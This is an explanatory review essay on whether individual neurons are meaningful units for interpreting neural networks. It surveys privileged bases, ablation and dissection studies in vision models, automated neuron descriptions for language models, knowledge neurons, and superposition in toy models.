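# Are individual neurons meaningful units for interpreting neural networks?

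## What is a neuron, and is its direction special?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the numbers that control this arithmetic, called weights, so even the people who build a network usually can't say how it arrives at its answers. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and its researchers have to start by choosing which parts of the network to look at.

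Individual neurons are the obvious candidates for units of interpretation because the network computes with them, and some look meaningful. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) shows one neuron that responds to table lamps and another, in a different image classifier, that responds to bicycle wheels. But many other neurons respond to unrelated things, and a concept could correspond to a combination of neurons just as well as to one. Researchers therefore disagree about whether to interpret neurons individually or look for meaningful combinations.

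### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The number a neuron outputs on a given input is its activation. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The other two neurons in the layer have sums of about 1.57 and −3.02, so their activations are about 1.57 and 0.

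The language models behind today's chatbots are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token's vector separately. The neurons are in the MLP layer. In its simplest form, leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

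$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad \text{output} = Vh.$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector. Each row of the matrix $W$ holds one neuron's input weights, $h$ lists all the neurons' activations, and each column of $V$ is the vector that one neuron adds to the output, scaled by its activation. The layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of $x$, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Current models such as Llama 3 mostly use gated neurons. A gated neuron applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum of $x$ and multiplies the result by a different weighted sum of $x$, so its activation can be negative or positive.

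The list $h$ is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and these axes together are the neuron basis. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. If a vector $v$ of length 1 gives the direction, the activation along it is $v \cdot h$. With the activations (0.67, 1.57, 0) from the example above and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the result is about 1.66. Putting all the weight on one neuron gives that neuron's activation, so a neuron is a special case of a direction. Researchers can do anything with $v \cdot h$ that they can do with a neuron's activation, such as searching for the inputs that make it largest or setting it to zero. A layer with 10,000 neurons has 10,000 axes and infinitely many other directions, so studying the axes in particular needs a reason.

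People hope to find directions that correspond to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working versions without committing firmly to any of them. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes polysemantic neurons as a main reason for preferring directions, and adds that standard statistical methods often find combinations of neurons that encode a single feature. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

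### What would make a neuron meaningful?

People on the two sides of this debate often have different evidence in mind when they call a unit meaningful. It helps to separate three tests:

1. **Description.** Someone can state what the unit responds to, in words that correctly predict its activation on new inputs.
2. **Intervention.** Changing the unit's activation changes the network's behaviour in the way that the description predicts. The usual method is ablation: set the activation to zero, or to its average, and see what the network does without it.
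3. **Comparison.** The unit does better at description and intervention than other directions in the same layer.

A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might respond only to images of snow while the later layers ignore it, so it has a good description but no effect. Or it might pass both the description and intervention tests while a thousand random directions pass them too, in which case the neuron is meaningful but its direction isn't special. The result of the comparison test also depends heavily on which directions the neuron is compared with, because random directions are easy to outperform and those an algorithm has selected for looking meaningful are much harder.

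### Why the axes might matter

There is an argument from the architecture alone for expecting neurons to do better than random directions. Start with an MLP layer that has no nonlinear function, so that $h = Wx$ and the output is $Vh$. Pick any rotation $R$ of the hidden space, with $R^\top$ the rotation that undoes it. Now replace $W$ by $RW$ and $V$ by $VR^\top$. The output is

$$VR^\top R W x = VWx,$$

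exactly what it was before. Every activation in the hidden layer is different and the network's behaviour is the same. If neuron 7 used to track Arabic script, that information now sits in some mixture of neurons, and the network works no worse for it. Nothing about the layer gives a meaning any reason to sit on an axis.

ReLU breaks this. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums 1 and −1. ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither coordinate is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the next weights can no longer undo the rotation. We can still reorder the neurons or multiply one by a positive constant, as long as the next weights compensate, but a general rotation changes the function the network computes.

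Elhage and colleagues use the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that the network's own operations single out in this way. Features may line up with neurons because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a network can cleanly apply a threshold to one feature by giving that feature its own neuron. This alignment is not guaranteed. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and its experiments include many cases where features do not line up with the axes.

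In a transformer, the MLP activations $h$ have a privileged basis. The case for one is much weaker for the MLP output $Vh$, because $V$ has already mixed the neurons together. This output is then added to the residual stream, the running sum of what the layers have produced so far. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* points out, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get the same model. Yet some studies that compared "neurons" with other units actually used the coordinates of MLP outputs. When Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used activations instead, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they needed about 100 times fewer units to account for a model's behaviour.

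The residual stream's axes are not completely arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. In a random set of axes, large values should spread out over all the coordinates. They then trained models with fixed random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers, and these models performed essentially as well as the original. So the special coordinates look like a side effect of training that the model doesn't need. They tentatively suspected that the cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and therefore treats the stored axes differently from rotated ones.

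In work from 2026, a single coordinate of the residual stream still seems like a poor place to look for meaning, so the case for interpreting individual neurons rests on MLP activations. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that researchers had so far described the stream's coordinate axes only by their unusual statistics and had not found a function for them. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted 13 different fixed rotations into small 12-layer language models, over 25 training runs, and the models all reached the same quality. Two ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point represented their concepts in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. These models have about 125 million parameters, so extrapolating from them calls for a little caution.

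### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were arguing about single neurons long before transformers existed. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine", which held that perception depends on a fairly small number of active high-level neurons, each standing for something specific. The caricature of this view is the "grandmother cell", which fires only when you see your grandmother. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that came surprisingly close to this. One of them, as Feucht and Bau recount, fired in response to photographs of the actress Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, to drawings of her and to her written name, but not to other famous actors. Such neurons became known as concept cells, but they remain contentious, and Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has since come to doubt this line of work.

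Advocates of distributed coding took the other side. They included Paul Smolensky and the parallel distributed processing group around David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who set out their programme in 1986. In their models, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Neuroscientists have also found population codes in the brain, in which a group of neurons carries information jointly, especially in the motor cortex. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which researchers decoded what an animal was doing from groups of neurons that were individually not very selective.

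"Distributed" can mean two different things. *Toy Models of Superposition* borrows an example with sixteen items, made from four shapes and four colours. A purely local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as "red triangle". A distributed code could instead use four shape neurons and four colour neurons, or it could give each item its own on-off pattern over only four neurons, since $2^4 = 16$. In the eight-neuron code, no neuron stands for a red triangle, but each neuron still has a simple meaning. In the four-neuron code, no single neuron needs to mean anything. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls the first kind composition and the second superposition. Evidence that a network's code is distributed therefore doesn't settle whether its neurons are individually interpretable.

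Interpretability researchers borrowed from both traditions. Barlow's tradition gave them an experimental routine: find the stimulus that makes a cell respond most, measure how selective the cell is, and see what goes wrong without it. The other tradition gave them the practice of treating a layer's state as one point in a space and decoding directions from it. Artificial networks also allow experiments that neuroscientists cannot do on a brain, including recording every neuron at once and rotating the axes to see if anything is lost.

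### Early tests on vision networks

The first experiments to compare neurons with other directions used networks that classify images. Most of these networks are convolutional, meaning that a unit applies the same weighted sum at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations. Below, "unit" usually means one such map.

In 2013, researchers usually studied a unit by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this for single units and for random directions in the same layers, using a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, a photograph classifier. The sets of images looked coherent in both cases. In the digit network, for example, the top images for one unit were digits with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction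 were digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning is in the space as a whole.

Of the three tests, the units passed the one for description but failed the one for comparison, because the other directions passed the description test too. But the evidence was thin. The researchers judged the images by eye and gave no score, and a handful of extreme images along almost any direction may look alike simply because the network places similar images near each other. Szegedy and colleagues note that the method explains only how the layer treats one subset of inputs.

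Bau and colleagues replaced the eye with a measurement. They assembled a set of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel, about 1,200 concepts in total. For each unit they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these regions $M$ with the labelled regions $L$ for each concept:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

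The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, although other thresholds reportedly don't change how networks rank against each other. Human raters partly supported the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters had found 194 of 256 units interpretable. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

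If Szegedy and colleagues were right, rotating the axes of a layer should change which concepts have detectors but not how many. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer, in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation need not affect the network's accuracy, because it comes after the nonlinear function and the next layer can undo it. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant loss in both networks tested. For most concepts, the best single unit was a better match than the best direction after rotation.

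I would weigh this result well above the earlier one, since it has a score and a much larger set of concepts.

The experiment misses any unit that tracks something not on its list of labels. It also compared single units only with random directions, so it can't show whether well-chosen combinations of units would do better. Bau and colleagues mention earlier findings that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units.

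Neither experiment touched the intervention test. Morcos and colleagues did, in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They gave each unit a selectivity score,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average over all the other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. Then they ablated the units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

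The damage from removing a unit did not increase with its selectivity. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Batch normalization, a common training technique, made networks more robust to ablation but also made their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods which concentrate on them may mislead. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes. Their results therefore don't directly bear on units that respond to features such as wheels or fur, because those units aren't selective for any one class.

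Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. One unit in their scene-recognition AlexNet responds to beds. Ablating it lowered accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The overall figure barely changes because a 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by about 0.06 points. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

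The largest of 365 drops will be above zero by chance even for a useless unit, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues supplied one by ablating random directions after a rotation, and found that ablating single units damaged particular classes more. They also trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network to predict, from a unit's responses, which of the 365 classes its ablation would damage most. On units from two other copies, the classifier was right about 39% of the time. This is decent evidence on the intervention test. The two papers are compatible, because selective units matter a lot for a few classes and very little on average across classes.

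No class depended entirely on a single unit. Ablating the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and ablating ten lowered it by over 40, so the network's ability to recognise a class such as bedrooms is spread over a modest group of units. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same layer with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each step, the class information spread more widely across the layer and far fewer units matched a labelled concept.

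## Can the meaning of a single neuron be described reliably?

The label "bed" for one of the units that Zhou and colleagues ablated came from a fixed list of concepts. The unit could actually respond to something narrower or broader than beds, or to something not on the list. Researchers who favour reading single neurons have since tried to describe them in free text and check the descriptions on new inputs. This has worked well for some closely studied neurons, but much less well across whole models.

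### Curves, trees and doors

The family of neurons whose description has the most thorough support is a set of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, a photograph classifier. Each responds to curves at a particular angle. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues began the Circuits thread, a series of articles about InceptionV1 in the online journal *Distill*. The opening article, *Zoom In*, gives seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to activate such a neuron show curves, and so do the photographs that activate it most. It also responds to drawn curves, and as a curve rotates, the neuron's activation falls while the activation of the neuron for the next angle rises. Its incoming weights combine shorter line segments into a curve, and later neurons combine curves into circles and other shapes. Finally, the researchers set the weights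 by hand according to their explanation and got neurons that behave much like the originals.

This is close to the best evidence a description can have. But curves are a favourable case, because anyone can draw them and they differ mainly in angle. The same thread describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

In *GAN Dissection* (2018), David Bau's group studied how units affect the output of networks that generate pictures of scenes. They found units whose activation maps coincided with trees. Setting these units to zero removed trees from pictures of churches and left the rest of the scene plausible. Switching on door units added a door, but only where a door makes sense, such as on a building and not in the sky. These units pass the intervention test, but as sets rather than individually. Zeroing the units for tables and chairs in conference rooms made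 these objects smaller or sparser but did not remove them.

Later systems automated the descriptions. MILAN, from Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2022), writes a phrase that fits the image regions where a neuron is most active. In MAIA (2024), a language model runs experiments in which it looks at the images that most activate a neuron, generates or edits images, checks the neuron's responses and revises its guess (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). On artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

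It is less clear how to score a description of a real neuron. MILAN's main evaluation compared its descriptions with phrases that crowd workers wrote after looking at the images that most activated each neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) objects that this assumes each neuron has one correct description. A polysemantic neuron doesn't have one, and neither does a neuron that responds to a visual pattern with no name.

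### Looking for a concept's neurons

Researchers can also start with a concept and search a language model for its neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's activations. They limited each probe to $k$ neurons and lowered $k$ from 256 to 1. If one neuron predicts a concept about as well as 256 do, that concept may have a dedicated neuron. The team tested over 100 features, such as the language of a text, the tense of a verb and a person's occupation, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

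The results depended on how deep in the network the neurons were. In the early layers, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to two-word expressions such as "social security" but not to either word in other contexts. For all 21 expressions, they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. But when they tested these neurons on much more text, the neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One was active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Yet adding up the activations of just three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

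Single neurons seemed easier to describe in the middle layers. Some were active on almost every token of French text and almost nowhere else, and one was active on the word "return" only in Go code. Ablating one of these context neurons made the model worse at predicting text in that neuron's context but barely affected its predictions in other contexts. Ablating one neuron raised the prediction loss on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest model, which has about 524,000. So a neuron in a large model may have very little effect even if it can be described well.

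On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per concept, but the effect varied by kind of concept. Facts about people tended to have their own single neurons only in larger models, while the number of neurons needed for parts of speech and two-word expressions changed little with size. A single-neuron probe can even do worse in a larger model, because where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

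A high probe score can also mislead. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which are so rare among randomly chosen words that they barely affected the score. This neuron's description is easy to correct, because "title or heading" is still one concept. But a neuron could also respond to something unrelated that is too rare to appear in any sample, which is why the researchers say they cannot prove that even their French neurons are monosemantic.

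### Neurons that recur across training runs

Another way to find meaningful neurons needs no list of concepts. If networks with different random starting points all develop a neuron with the same behaviour, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in this way. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated the activations of each neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the other four. They then computed an excess correlation for neuron $i$:

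$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_{j}\,\rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\,\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right).$$

Here $m$ runs over the other four copies, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with axis $j$ after an approximately random rotation of each layer. Because of the subtraction, a neuron scores well only if it matches some neuron much better than it matches arbitrary directions.

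In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, a threshold the researchers acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT-2 small, the share was 4.2%. These neurons still stood out because they were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a detector for one specific thing, and most had a clear interpretation.

Neurons in the largest family each respond to a single word or part of a word. This family includes neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, each active on its letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token (whether it contains a comma, for instance), the position in the text, or grammatical properties such as negation and plurals. Some respond to topics, including medicine and places in Japan.

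Some neurons in late layers are easier to understand from their effect on the next prediction. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Others lower the probability of a whole class of tokens, but are more active when the next token belongs to that class. Someone who looked only at when a year-suppressing neuron is active might wrongly conclude that it makes years more likely.

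The percentages are small, even though the copies shared an architecture and training data, which should make matches as easy as possible to find. But a neuron with a clear meaning in only one copy would fail this test, so 1–5% isn't an estimate of how many neurons are interpretable. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, report that ablating all the recurring neurons in GPT-2 small, under 6% of the total, changed the model's predictions far more than ablating all the others. This would make the recurring neurons very important, but the result needs replication because it is surprising that a model could lose some 94% of its neurons with little change. Much of the effect also came from the first layer.

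### Explaining every neuron

Checking neurons by hand takes too long for a whole model. In 2023 a team at OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. Their subject was GPT-2 XL, with 307,200 neurons, and the method had four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short text excerpts and record the neuron's activation on each token.
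2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the explanation, without the activations, to a second copy of GPT-4. This simulator predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some other excerpts.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A more direct test would replace GPT-2 XL's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much its output changes. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team found that the correlation was a reasonable substitute for this compute-intensive test, and mostly used the correlation.

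OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but it considered most of these neurons not very interesting. Scores improved with a stronger explainer and fell sharply when the subject model was larger. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

The team also tried the comparison test. They took a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted the explanation better, and repeated the two steps. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The gap is large, but the directions were optimised for the same score used in the comparison, and the neurons were not. Layer 10 therefore contains directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons, but the test doesn't show whether GPT-2 XL uses them.

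The explanations scoring 0.8 or more should be the best case for single neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 of them and tested a random 300. For each explanation, they had a language model list words and phrases it covers, then put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. The neurons were active on 64% of these sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neurons were active, and the explanations covered only 50% of it. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

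This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as a response. Still, Huang and colleagues show how a bad explanation can earn a high score under OpenAI's method, which used five excerpts with top activations and five random excerpts per neuron. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", and the five random ones will almost never contain "2001", so the mistake goes unnoticed.

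Huang and colleagues also tested for causal effects. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran swaps like this on tasks such as converting units, changing verb tense and naming capitals, each time using the neurons whose explanations best matched the concept. Swapping these neurons' activations had about as much effect as swapping those of randomly chosen neurons, except on tasks with numbers, where the effect was somewhat larger.

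Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better than either group, so part of the failure was due to GPT-4's explanations rather than the neurons. But even in the first layer, it took the top 20% of neurons, over 1,000, to get 80% of the effect, and the researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. A swap is a harder test than the ablations in vision networks, because the neuron has to carry the year more or less by itself rather than just make some difference.

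Transluce, a research lab, improved on OpenAI's method in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at about five cents each. Because these neurons are gated, the researchers described the most positive and most negative activations separately. They marked the strongly activating words in each excerpt instead of listing a number for every token. Most importantly, they generated 25 candidate descriptions and kept the one with the best score. For one neuron, a candidate about technical terms scored 0.04, while one about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. They also trained a small model as the simulator and trained the explainer on earlier winning descriptions.

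On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers, could see the scores and revise, and took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. OpenAI's average had been 0.151, though for a different model and different text. It is hard to say how much of the improvement is real, because Transluce had trained its simulator on descriptions much like the ones it was scoring. With a simulator without that training, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, which is decent evidence that they match a careful person's but weaker evidence that either are accurate.

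### The problem with top activations

OpenAI and Transluce both wrote their descriptions from the excerpts that activated each neuron most, then scored them largely on other high-activation excerpts, which made up 20 of Transluce's 25 scoring excerpts. But a neuron is rarely near its maximum in ordinary use. Choi and colleagues mention that neurons with a strong influence on a behaviour sometimes had activations below the range the descriptions covered. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

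Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how well descriptions of vision neurons match the neurons' behavior over the full range of activations. They chose 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers and evaluated descriptions of them from five methods. Crowd workers marked which images contained the described concept, and the researchers estimated the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activation over the full set of test images.

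The five methods had average correlations between 0.12 and 0.19. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so even the best method accounted for under 4%. The crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which lowered the correlations. But when a model replaced the workers, the best method still reached only 0.24 on one network and 0.30 on the other. Despite its experiments, MAIA averaged 0.12 with the crowd workers, no better than simpler methods.

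Linear explanation, which fits a neuron's activation over its entire range, performed best. Its full form describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but Oikarinen and colleagues allowed only one concept per neuron when comparing it with the other methods. In the automated test, one version's score on one network rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when it could use about four concepts instead of one. The longer descriptions are better, but they lose some of the simplicity that made single neurons attractive, because a reader has to keep four weighted concepts in mind.

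Another proposal is that different activation levels of one neuron have different meanings. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations on texts with labels such as "sports" or "business". For each unit and label, they took a range around the average activation. To remove a concept from the model, they intervened on a unit only when its activation was inside that concept's range. This reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with disabling the unit entirely, and by up to 14 points on a Llama model.

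However, they use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the hidden state between layers, not units inside an MLP layer. They found that the activations for each label followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, with different averages for different labels. An arbitrary direction that mixes many small influences could easily show the same pattern. The method may well be useful for editing a model, but it is not much evidence that individual neurons have meanings.

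### Do single neurons store facts?

The boldest claim for single neurons is that a language model stores a particular fact in a few of them. Damai Dai and colleagues proposed this in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), using BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value. Each neuron's score was the summed effect of these steps on the probability of the right answer. They called the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of a fact its knowledge neurons, and found about four per fact.

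Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' output weights and adding the new answer's. BERT then gave the new answer in about a third of cases, but never when they edited random neurons instead.

Some of this follows from how the neurons were selected. The search picks those that most affect an answer's probability, so it is unsurprising that they affect it more than random neurons do. The edits are stronger evidence, but they failed about two times out of three.

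In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Jingcheng Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these", and found neurons for it, as Dai and colleagues had for facts. Few people would call grammatical agreement a stored fact, so finding such neurons cannot by itself show that a model stores knowledge in them. Suppressing the grammar neurons shifted the words' probabilities, but usually not enough to change which word was more likely.

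Niu and colleagues also tested whether edits to a fact carry over to related questions. A model that has really learned a new capital for a country should also name the country when given the city, and should give the same answer when the question uses a synonym. They mainly tested ROME, a later method that rewrites a whole MLP weight matrix instead of a few neurons, and its edits often failed to carry over. They concluded that MLP weights hold patterns that help produce the right word, and that explaining how a model recalls facts also requires looking at its attention layers.

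## Why do many neurons respond to unrelated things?

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, so no short description fits them. The standard example is a vision neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers who reject neurons as units think mixing meanings is an efficient way for a network to use a limited number of neurons, so they expect it to be common in any well-trained model.

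### Three features in two dimensions

The explanation they favour is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the network's direction for one feature. To recover a feature's value, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction, adds a constant and applies ReLU.

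Suppose there are three features, two dimensions and no constants. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

When only the first feature is active, with value 1, $h$ is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. When the first two features are both active, $h$ is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network outputs half the correct value for each active feature. When all three are active, their directions sum to zero and the network outputs only zeros.

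Whether this arrangement helps depends on how often the features are active. Suppose each feature has value 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others, and is otherwise 0. The network could instead give two features an axis each and ignore the third, which produces a squared error of 1 whenever the third is active, or $p$ on average. The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which averages out at $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. At $p = 1/2$ the triangle is slightly worse, with an average error of 0.56 against 0.5. At $p = 1/100$ its average error is 0.00015 against 0.01, about 66 times smaller.

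Many features of text are much rarer than that. Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of the tokens that Bricken and colleagues trained on. Storing extra features this way also requires the ReLU, because without it the two readings of −0.5 would remain as errors. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

The first axis has the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, and the second has 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Someone who studied either axis alone would see it respond to two or three unrelated things. Some mixing is unavoidable once a layer represents more features than it has axes.

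The arithmetic may also explain why the meanings in a mixture often have so little in common. Features that share space cause errors only when they are active together, so combining features that rarely occur together causes the fewest errors. Bricken and colleagues explain a neuron that responds to several non-English languages this way, since a passage is seldom in two of them at once.

### From directions to neurons

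The hidden layer in this toy model has no privileged basis, so the model can't show what happens when each neuron has its own nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, giving $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. The features now aligned with the neurons. When the features were often active, each neuron tended to represent one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

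In that version the hidden ReLU is not useful, and the networks bypassed it where possible. A second experiment made it useful by requiring the network to output the absolute value of every feature. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons should be enough for 20 features. But when given 100 sparse features, the networks computed approximate absolute values for more features than they had neurons, which shows that superposition can support calculation as well as storage.

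When features were moderately rare, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations seem to reflect only its main feature, while its weaker ones reflect a mix of features. This would explain why descriptions based on top activations work so poorly over a neuron's full range.

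These networks are tiny and their features are synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real models. In 2023, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found three early-layer neurons that jointly picked out "social security", which hints that something does carry over.

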